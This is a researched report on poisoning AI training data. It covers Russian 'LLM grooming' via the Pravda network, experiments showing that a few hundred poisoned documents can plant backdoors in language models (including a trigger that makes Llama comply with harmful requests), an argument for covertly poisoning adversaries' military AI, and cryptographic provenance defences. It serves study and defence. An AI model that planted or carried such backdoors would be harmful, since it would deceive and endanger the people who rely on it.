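The best-known suspected attempt to poison training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages. Few people seem to read the sites. Disinformation researchers at the American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they called this the network's "potential intent".

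Most published tests concern articles that a chatbot finds in a web search while answering, rather than articles it was trained on. Influencing a chatbot through search results is not poisoning in the strict sense.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's description of the campaign, which refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data" rather than the training data mentioned in the headline.

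In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that hardly anyone except Pravda had written about. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of such "data voids", and found little evidence of grooming.

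Their study was small, with English questions asked on a single day, but it shows why NewsGuard's figure depends so heavily on the choice of questions. The two explanations are compatible, because an operator who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids and can create new ones by inventing stories that no reputable outlet has covered. The problem persists in newer chatbots. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five AI models about claims from another Russian propaganda outfit, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos, too, was concerned mainly with what chatbots find when they search the web.

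The most direct evidence on training comes from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release. The articles are available to any developer who uses the archive without filtering it.

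Nobody has shown that the Pravda network's articles changed a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. It reproduced a 2023 article about Ukrainian biolabs from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost exactly. But the model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether models absorb them. Pages in the Common Crawl archive may also never reach a model. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site in Doppelgänger, a different Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. TildeOpen's developers removed Pravda's domains before training. Hershkovitz's statement that the network "successfully poisons AI training data" therefore goes further than this evidence supports.

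Blocking the Pravda network's domains may not keep its claims out of training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in notes that X users attach to posts. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. If an editor has restated a Pravda claim in an article, a developer who blocks every Pravda site will still train on the claim.

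The evidence that state propaganda in general can influence models through training is better. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced state-coordinated media in open training collections, ran training experiments and audited commercial models. The effect could be strongest in languages with little other text online. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web data examined in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Most state media content is not poisoning, because governments have long produced it for human readers, but its influence shows that propaganda published online can affect models in the way Pravda's operators are suspected of attempting.

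### Incidents, plans and open advocacy

Leaked documents from a different Russian organisation give clearer evidence of intent. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises the plans, which include about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and monthly edits to "train" six AI platforms. At least three imitation Wikipedias for Armenia went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents describe the agency's proposals but do not establish that any model changed.

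In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, by sending it racist messages, and within 16 hours it was posting racist messages of its own. Some artists now use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that models trained on them without permission will malfunction. Other well-known cases of poisoning are demonstrations by researchers, such as work by Carlini and colleagues and a 2018 experiment that corrupted a model for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin.

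Hershkovitz's survey includes no attack on a pool that allies had built together, and neither NSA nor Carlini and colleagues report one. This is only mildly reassuring, because an alliance that discovered such an attack would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and a backdoor might go unnoticed while dormant.

Major Aaron Conti, a serving US Army lawyer, has publicly argued that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military systems, for example so that their drones misidentify American vehicles. The Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's institute for the law of war, published Conti's article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, in 2025. Under the law Conti cites, such an operation would require a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress. The article gives Conti's personal views, not American policy, and is not evidence that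 any government has done this.

Conti thinks an engineer working secretly inside the adversary's programme would have the best chance of success, though recruiting one would be the hardest and riskiest approach. Other possible entry points are research laboratories, military contractors and data repositories. Conti favours small distortions that accumulate slowly and backdoors that stay dormant until particular conditions arise. Conti expects only a modest gain, a higher likelihood of misidentification. Conti also acknowledges that an adversary might keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States if it killed civilians.

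Conti expects adversaries to try the same against American systems and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. In the five-member illustration, four-fifths of the pool is foreign-derived for each member.

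## How much poison is enough

A common argument holds that a shared pool is hard to poison because each member supplies only a small part of the data, and clean records from the other members dilute any harm it does. On this view, harm is proportional to the share of the data that is corrupted, so the 250 poisoned images in the five-member illustration, which are 0.25% of the pool, should spoil about one answer in 400.

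The first premise fits the open web better than an alliance, where one member of five controls a fifth of the data. Even a smaller part may be enough, since in experiments on a defence called SafeNet, one data owner of twenty could implant a backdoor. The other two premises depend on whether an attack must poison a certain fraction of the training data or a certain number of records. If the fraction matters, a pool becomes safer as it grows, but if the number matters, growth gives no protection and leaves the curator with more records to inspect.

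### 250 documents among billions of words

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported the largest experiment on this question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (also called weights). Each model normally trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each training set and repeated every combination three times.

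The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, and the models wrote normally without it. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

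The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the normal training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed over 5,000 for the largest.

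One likely reason is that, as with the white square on the tanks, clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest another, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

They then tested more directly whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. They continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the midpoint of its original training and added a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had about the same attack success rate, which is the percentage of test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

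The model needed more poisoned examples only when many of them fell into the same batch. A training program adjusts the weights after each batch, and the researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. Engineers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poison across batches, so this effect gives a curator little protection.

### Adapting an existing model

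An ally with a few thousand records of its own is more likely to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing one further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. They planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula that fits their results is

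attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact form should not be taken too seriously, since the researchers note that many other formulas would fit about as well.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered far more than the size of the dataset. It took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. A curator who controls the training could therefore make a backdoor harder to plant by lowering the learning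 rate, but the model would also learn everything else more slowly.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the attack success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though all the backdoors worked almost perfectly at first. In Llama, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

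Targeted correction worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and a similar treatment brought Pythia's close to zero. But the researchers knew the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. A curator who didn't know which vehicle the attacker wanted to hide, or what the attacker wanted the model to call it, would find it harder to choose corrective examples.

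Results from other studies differ on how well backdoors survive further training. Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models. The road sign detector that Gu and colleagues retrained also kept part of its backdoor. An alliance that keeps adding clean data may gradually weaken a backdoor, but a dishonest member can add more poison with each contribution.

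Souly and colleagues studied only text models with simple backdoors, and their largest models were small compared with the leading commercial ones. They didn't show that a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive all the later stages a commercial model goes through. More complex behaviour may also need more poison, though calling a marked tank a truck is arguably no more complex than switching to German.

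### How the count varies

Later studies mostly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies a great deal. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that operates software tools, in which no backdoor took hold below about 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data.

At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports successful attacks with a few dozen poisoned examples or fewer. Its experiments used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples had a barely detectable effect. With 19 the attack worked about half the time, and with 23 it worked more than 90% of the time. A model with 7 billion parameters needed 15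 or fewer for the same reliability. In the smaller model, the attack's success rate rose much faster than the number of poisoned examples.

Some models resist an attack that works on others. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor on models of different sizes and found no clear pattern. Backdoors that caused misclassification worked almost every time on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that model was among the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it refusing requests. Backdoors that changed the sentiment of an answer worked on models with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters but failed on those with 7 billion and 70 billion. Using 250 poisoned records therefore does not guarantee that an attack will succeed, and an attack with fewer may still work.

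Studies of image poisoning usually report the amount of poison as a share of the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an attack on YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in pictures, in which the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack success rate rose with the poison share and levelled off above 0.9%, while the detector still worked normally on other scenes. In preliminary tests, *RPP* (2026) found success rates above 95% with a poison share of 0.3%, in datasets where some classes had far more examples than others. A military pool may well be similarly unbalanced, with thousands of pictures of common trucks and very few of a rare missile launcher.

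In the five-member illustration, 0.3% of the pool is 300 images and 0.9% is 900. One member could supply either amount by corrupting less than 5% of its contribution. It is less certain for images than for text that 300 poisoned samples would still be enough in a pool ten times as large.

Image experiments confirm that a backdoor can succeed with little loss of accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several simple classifiers on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time. Even with a fifth of the training data poisoned, accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 3.3 percentage points.

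### When more clean data helps the attacker

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data mostly made no difference to the attack. Clarke and colleagues found cases where the attack needed it, such as a model that learned to answer Michael in German only after they mixed in ordinary lists of numbers. Extra training time does not explain that result, because the model never answered in German when they trained it on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had required.

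They also varied the share of poisoned lists while keeping the training set at 30,000 lists. With no poison, the model gave no German answers. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell to zero when all of them were.

Clean data of the wrong type did not help the attack. In the handwritten-digit experiment, adding 9,000 clean images of digits that the attacker had not mislabelled weakened the backdoor slightly, from 9.8% to 6.2%.

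Clarke and colleagues extend their regression model into a formula for L, the fraction of the unwanted behaviour that the model learns to show when the trigger appears:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (a) or to the trigger (c), and c is much larger than a.

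The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. In this model, more clean data can only bring L closer to a ceiling set by the number of poisoned examples, 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 77% here. With only 250 poisoned examples, the ceiling would be 14%, however much clean data the curator added.

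The experiments broadly fit the formula. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B, the main language model in the study, needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. But the formula doesn't explain why a second language model learned the behaviour without any clean data after seeing about 50,000 poisoned lists. It also doesn't account for the finding that more clean data weakened the attack once the average batch contained less than one poisoned list. Souly and colleagues saw no such weakening in their largest models, which were trained on roughly one poisoned document per billion tokens.

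Diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes protects a model, but a curator cannot assume that it will. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which it did. In one, an attacker who poisoned less than about 5% of the human preference judgments used in training could not create a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

### False links that honest data contradicts

Dilution is more likely to work when the other members' records contradict the poison. In *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019) studied ten parties that train a model together without seeing one another's data, a situation close to an alliance. One party tries to create a false link between an ordinary attribute and a label. In their motivating example, a bank teaches a shared model to reject mortgage applicants of a certain race or gender, so that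 its competitors turn those applicants away and it can take them as customers.

The researchers tested the attack on three public datasets, each divided among the ten parties. In the first, which holds personal records, the attacker linked being Black with a low level of education. In the second, the attacker linked single men with credit card default, and in the third, the word "Computer" in an online post with the topic of baseball. They then measured how often the model gave the attacker's label to records with the chosen attribute.

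| Dataset | Attacker's label, no contamination | Attacker's label, 5% of all records contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Personal records | 0% | 22% |
| Credit cards | 11% | 23% |
| Online posts | 0% | 37% |

These effects are large enough to matter to a loan applicant, but modest for the effort required. Since each party held a tenth of the data, the attacker had to corrupt half of its own contribution to poison 5% of the total.

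This is probably because the honest parties also had records of single men, most of whom had paid their bills, and each of those records helped correct the model. But no honest record contradicts the link to the white square. Clean data should therefore protect a model best against false links to common features such as snow or mud, provided that several members have photographed both tanks and trucks in those conditions.

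Checking accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning to the victims. In this design, a trusted server gives a party the shared model only if it makes fewer errors than a model trained on that party's data alone. Contamination reduced the shared model's advantage, but the model still made fewer errors on every dataset, so all the parties would have accepted it.

### Hiding the contributor from the model

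Simple checks on the parties' data missed small amounts of contamination, so Hayes and Ohrimenko changed the training instead. They added a second model, g, which looks at the main model's output for a record and tries to guess which party supplied that record. The main model, f, learns to predict the right labels while making g's guesses as poor as possible. The training looks for a balance in

minimise over f, maximise over g: c · L_g − L_f

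where L_f measures how well f predicts the labels, L_g measures how well g identifies the party, and c sets the importance of hiding the party. Hayes and Ohrimenko used c = 3.

If only one party's records link single men with default, a model that learns the link will treat that party's records differently. This difference helps g identify which party a record came from, and f, the main model, is penalized for it. Training therefore pushes f to keep patterns that all the parties share and drop those that come from only one. The curator doesn't need to know which party is dishonest or which attribute it has chosen.

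The defence sharply reduced the false links on all three datasets, and the defended model was also the most accurate on the validation records. On the personal records, the false link appeared about as rarely as in a model that one honest party had trained alone. A variant of the defence still reduced the effect when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties. That is unusual, since many defences need most contributors to be honest.

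Hayes and Ohrimenko also checked whether the defence would harm honest parties with different kinds of data. They divided the personal records among nine parties by occupation. With the defence, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%. Another model could identify which party a record came from 64.2% of the time without the defence and 19.3% with it. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

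This is encouraging, but an alliance might lose more than those nine parties did. If only one member has photographed vehicles in the desert, the patterns the model learns from those images are specific to that member. A defence that suppresses such patterns could remove the knowledge the others joined to get. The researchers acknowledge that there may be no model that is both fully accurate and free of contributor-specific patterns, and that training may fail to find one if it exists.

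They also did not test the defence on backdoors with an artificial trigger. In the five-member illustration, 250 images of marked tanks among a member's 20,000 would hardly change the overall pattern of outputs for that member, so g might have little to detect.

### A guarantee for any learning problem

Every experiment leaves open the possibility that a better training method would have stopped the attack. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) proved in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* that no training method can rule out all harm if the training could already go wrong by chance.

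Suppose m parties contribute data and an attacker controls k of them. The attacker can change the data of those k parties, but the probability distribution from which each record comes must stay within a distance p of the honest one. The value of p ranges from 0, where the attacker can change nothing, to 1, where it has full control over those parties' data. If p is 0.1, for example, the attacker could replace a tenth of each party's records.

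Now choose any bad outcome, such as a finished model that misidentifies a particular tank. Let μ be the probability of this outcome when everyone is honest. It is usually above zero, because the parties might happen to collect an unlucky set of pictures. The theorem states that some attack raises the probability to about

μ^(1 − p·k/m)

For a small attack, the increase is roughly μ · ln(1/μ) · p·k/m, so it grows in proportion to the share of the data the attacker controls. If the attacker fully controls its parties (p = 1), the full expression becomes μ^(1 − k/m). Cryptographers had known this bound since the 1980s from work on groups that toss a coin together while some members cheat. For an alliance of five, it gives the following figures.

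| Members the attacker controls (illustration) | If the chance of failure was 5% | If it was 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| One | 9% | 2.5% |
| Two | 17% | 6% |
| Three | 30% | 16% |

The attack uses no false labels. When a corrupted party is due to contribute, the attacker draws a record from that party's honest distribution and simulates how the rest of the training might go. It repeats this with new records until a simulation ends in the bad outcome, then sends the record used in that simulation. Every record it sends could have come from an honest party, so inspecting records one at a time would not expose the attack. This resembles the ally that sends only genuine photographs but selects them to mislead.

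Mahloujifar and colleagues attach several conditions to the result:

- The bad outcome must already be possible. If μ is zero, the attack achieves nothing.
- The attacker must be able to draw samples that resemble every party's data, including the honest ones, and to follow the effect of contributions as they arrive. The researchers defend this generous assumption as normal in cryptography, where a system should be secure even if the attacker has learned a lot.
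- The attacker chooses its parties at the start. The proof shows that some group of k parties gives it this much power, and other groups may give it less.
- The contributions must fully determine the finished model. If the training involves random choices of its own, the attacker needs to know those too.

Secrecy among allies helps protect them, because a member that knows little about the others' data would find the simulation hard to run. But the theorem also covers federated learning, where the attacker only needs to see how each round of updates changes the shared model.

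At first, the theorem seems to conflict with the experiments on backdoors. A member that replaces 250 of its 20,000 images has changed 1.25% of them, so p·k/m is 0.0125 × 1/5, or 0.0025. By the formula, this raises a 5% chance of failure to only 5.04%. Yet Souly and colleagues used a far smaller share of poisoned data, and their models failed reliably whenever the trigger appeared.

The two results are consistent because the theorem gives only a minimum for the harm an attacker can do. It shows that an attacker who never uses a wrong label can do some harm against any learning method, including methods with built-in defences. An attacker who plants a backdoor has an easier job because it can use false labels, only has to make the model fail on inputs it has marked, and picks a mark that no honest record contains. A curator may be able to block the backdoor, but the weaker attack in the theorem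 would remain.

The poison's effect also depends on how reliable the training was to begin with. If an honest alliance of five would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of misidentifying a certain tank, one corrupted member can raise it to about 6 in 10,000. Robust learning methods, which limit the error that a given share of bad data can cause, are compatible with the theorem because they can make the bad outcome so rare that a sixfold increase hardly matters.

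## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

To keep poisoned data out of a shared dataset, a curator first needs to know what the dataset contains and who sent it. Data have integrity if nobody has changed them since a stated moment, and authenticity if they come from the party named as their source. Cryptography can give strong evidence of both, but no evidence that the data are true. For example, a signature on a picture of a tank can be valid even if the picture is labelled "truck".

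Official uses of the word "integrity" can blur these distinctions. NSA quotes a US intelligence definition of integrity as the degree to which data can be trusted, given their origin, history and conformity with rules. But a curator who says a batch passed its integrity checks may mean only that the files arrived unchanged.

### One delivery of 20,000 images

In the five-member illustration, suppose one member is about to send its 20,000 labelled images to the curator. Its computer first runs each image, together with its label, through a hash function such as SHA-384, which is on the list of algorithms approved for US national security systems (Stern, 2026). SHA-384 turns a file of any size into a string of 384 bits that changes if the file does, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The hash has to cover the label as well as the image, or someone could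 relabel an image of a tank without changing the hash.

The member puts the 20,000 hashes in a list and signs it with a private key, which it keeps secret. The signing program combines this key with a hash of the list to produce the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key, which the member publishes, to check that the signature fits the list, but only the holder of the private key can make one that does. The curator also needs to know that the public key belongs to this member. Usually a certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, signs a statement linking the key to the member's name.

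For large collections there is a more compact method, the hash tree. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, use it in an internet standard for preserving evidence about old files. In its simplest form, the program joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". The last hash, called the root, depends on every image and label in the delivery, so signing the root covers them all. A member can later prove that one image was in the delivery without showing the other 19,999. To do so, it reveals about 15 other hashes, since 15 rounds of pairing are enough for 20,000 files.

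When the delivery arrives, the curator recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and adds an entry to a log. The entry gives the sender, the date, the hash of the list and the signature. To make the log append-only, the curator also computes a running hash:

h_k = H(h_(k−1) ‖ entry_k)

Each value includes the one before it, so the latest value depends on every entry in the log. The curator sends that value to all five members, who each keep a copy.

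### An altered file, a denial and a rewritten log

If an intruder gets into the curator's storage and adds a white square to one picture of a tank, that picture will no longer match the list when the training program recomputes the hashes. The intruder could also put the new hash in the list, but then the member's signature on the list would fail. Without the signature, changing both the file and the list would leave no mismatch. In this situation, the NSA advises aborting the training run and auditing the whole database.

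The curator now knows which picture changed, but cannot rebuild the original from its hash and needs a clean copy from another source. DSHR's Blog (2011), which covers digital preservation, distinguishes detecting tampering from recovering from it in this way. It also points out that a signature is useless to a reader whose copy of the public key is corrupt. Signing therefore reduces the task of protecting 20,000 images to protecting one short key. Five allies can manage this more easily than people on the open web, since their representatives can exchange keys in person.

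The alliance may find mislabelled tanks in the delivery six months later, and the member may deny having sent them. The signature matches the member's public key, so somebody used its private key. The member can still argue that a thief stole the key. This may be true, and cryptography cannot rule it out. An independent timestamp limits that argument by proving that the signature existed by a certain time. The timestamping service takes a single hash of the list and its signature, adds the current time and signs both. If the timestamp is from March and the theft happened in June, the thief did not make that signature.

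The curator might also rewrite the log, perhaps to hide that it accepted a batch without checking it. It cannot forge a member's signature, but it can delete an entry and recompute every later hash, and the new log will be internally consistent. The members can detect this only because they kept the old running hash, which the new log does not reproduce. To avoid detection, the curator could keep two logs and show each to different members. To catch that, the members have to compare their latest running hashes directly with one another.

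The NSA recommends an append-only ledger so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". Barclay and colleagues propose a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations hold jointly, for partners who have no formal trust relationship. Both designs protect false entries from alteration as well as true ones. If the ledger holds only hashes, the curator can still delete an image that a member wants back, and Gondrom and colleagues note that deleting one file does not affect the proof for any other file in the tree.

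### When the member signs the poison

Suppose instead that the intruder is inside the member's labelling system, and adds white squares to 250 pictures of tanks and changes their labels to "truck" before anyone computes a hash. The member's staff don't notice, so they hash the 20,000 files, sign the list and send it.

At the curator's end, every hash matches, the signature is valid, the certificate is current and the log is consistent, but the model still learns the backdoor. The result would be the same if the member had planted the squares itself. Better cryptography would not help, because the attack does not depend on breaking it.

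The signature is still useful because it gives the curator a named member to approach, even if that member turns out to be a victim. It also stops outsiders from submitting images in a member's name, so an attacker has to get inside a member or corrupt one of its sources. Because the signature fixes the version, investigators can examine the exact files that went into training, and the member cannot quietly substitute clean ones. The list identifies every record in the delivery, so the curator can later remove them all from the pool. Removing them does not repair a model that has already trained on them, and the alliance would have to retrain it or find some other way to remove the backdoor.

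Hashes, signatures and provenance records do not assure the curator that the labels are right, and the curator cannot use them to tell a dishonest member from a hacked one. The number of signatures also does not show how many independent sources agree, since several members may have bought their pictures from the same vendor.

### Recording labels and edits

A member's signature on a delivery doesn't cover what happened to the pictures before they were signed. Provenance records are meant to fill that gap. Barclay and colleagues borrow the idea from manufacturing, where a bill of materials might specify six bolts of a certain size, and a bill of lots identifies the batch the bolts used came from. They drew up a bill of lots for their London traffic model. With such a record, an engineer can trace one of the model's decisions back to the training images and the people who prepared them. The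 engineer can also trace a bad batch forward to everything made with it, though a system that handles one direction well may not handle the other.

The NSA advises signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the changed version. In the five-member example, the record for one picture might contain the following entries.

| Step (illustration) | Who signs | What the entry contains |
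|---|---|---|
| A drone takes the picture | The camera | Hash of the picture, time, camera number |
| An annotator labels it | The annotator | Hash of the picture, the label |
| The curator shrinks it | The engineer who runs the program | Hashes of the old and new pictures, program version |
| The alliance trains a model | The trainer | Hash of the file list, training settings, hash of the finished weights |

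If a label is wrong, the provenance record lets the alliance find the annotator as well as the member that supplied the picture. But each entry in the record is only a signed statement by the person who made it. The hash of a shrunken picture bears no resemblance to the hash of the original, so the hashes don't show whether an engineer only shrank the picture or also added a white square. To find out, someone has to shrink the original again and compare the results.

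Checking the entry for the training run is harder still. The trainer could sign the agreed file list and then train on something else. Another member could catch this by repeating the training, but it would need all the data, a lot of computing power and a record of every random choice the program made. In federated learning, that member would not have the data. A signature on a model update shows who sent it but doesn't show anything about the images used to produce it.

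For pictures, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching provenance records to a file. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software collects statements, called assertions, and wraps them in a claim, which it signs. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, and a file's manifests make up its history. Readers decide whether to believe that history based on who signed it. The NSA quotes a caution that this information alone cannot show whether the content is true.

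Anyone can strip such a record from a file, and software can do so by saving a picture without its metadata. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, therefore describes a more durable version that adds a digital watermark to the picture and a system that matches the picture's visual fingerprint, so a reader can find the record again. In training data, however, a model could learn to treat one member's watermark as a false cue for a vehicle, just as it could with one member's blurring.

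### Signing at the sensor

The earliest place to sign a picture is inside the camera. In May, Canon (2026) launched a system for news organisations that issues certificates to two of its camera models, applies trusted timestamps and lets editors verify a picture's history. Nikon's similar function records the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. If a military drone signed its pictures this way, an intruder in the member's labelling system could still alter a picture but could not pass the altered version off as the camera's original.

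This works only if the camera signs nothing except what its sensor recorded. Nikon released the signing function for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw eight days later. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature was genuine, and the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the fake. Every later check would have confirmed that the file had not changed since the camera signed it.

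Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, but a camera that had not connected to Nikon's servers could go on signing. The available checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept Horshack's picture. They rejected it when Horshack made them check. An alliance would face the same difficulty with drones that spend long periods offline or fall into enemy hands. The curator would need to check for revoked certificates itself whenever files arrived.

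Even a camera without such a flaw will sign a photograph of an inflatable tank. It also cannot sign the label, because a person or program adds the label later. An attacker can therefore mislabel tanks as trucks without invalidating any camera signature.

Members may not want to share camera records, because these could reveal the same secrets that lead allies to withhold data. If each of 20,000 pictures carried a camera number and a time, the curator could count a member's drones and work out how often each one flew. A member might reasonably remove these details and sign the delivery only as a country.

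As a compromise, the member could keep the camera record and send only a hash of the record combined with a long random number, so that nobody could find the contents by guessing. In a dispute, the member would reveal the record and the number, and the curator could confirm that they matched the hash. The member could not change its account after sending the hash, though it could have written a false record in the first place.

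### How long a signature lasts

The evidence from a signature weakens with age. Gondrom and colleagues mention archives that must keep signed data for 30 years or more, during which algorithms can weaken and certificates can become invalid. The main long-term threat is a large quantum computer. Most signatures today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and such a machine could solve the mathematical problems behind both. An attacker could then work out a member's private key from its public one and sign poisoned deliveries in that member's name. NSA calls this type of threat "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

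A forger could also backdate a delivery. In *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, a mailing-list discussion among users of an encryption program, Hansen (2026) argues that backdated signatures are not a serious threat. If a 25-year-old contract turned up with no other trace of its existence, lawyers would point out that anyone could now forge the signature. That argument works well against forged contracts, but a member of an alliance could also use it to disown a delivery it had sent. The shared log helps in both cases because the history that all five members' running hashes confirm would include a genuine delivery but not a forged one. Quantum computers also threaten hash functions much less than they threaten today's signatures.

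NSA advises anyone who trains AI systems to sign datasets with quantum-resistant algorithms. Stern's list gives ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general, and LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware, the built-in software of a device. Firmware matters for cameras that sign their own pictures. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, NSA told operators of national security systems on 2 December 2026 to prioritize firmware signatures and the hardware on which a device's security rests, because both may be impossible to update after purchase. An alliance that buys drones with an older algorithm built in may have to replace them.

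### Weaknesses that AI has found

AI systems have started to find flaws in cryptography, including in newer schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme that no production system uses.

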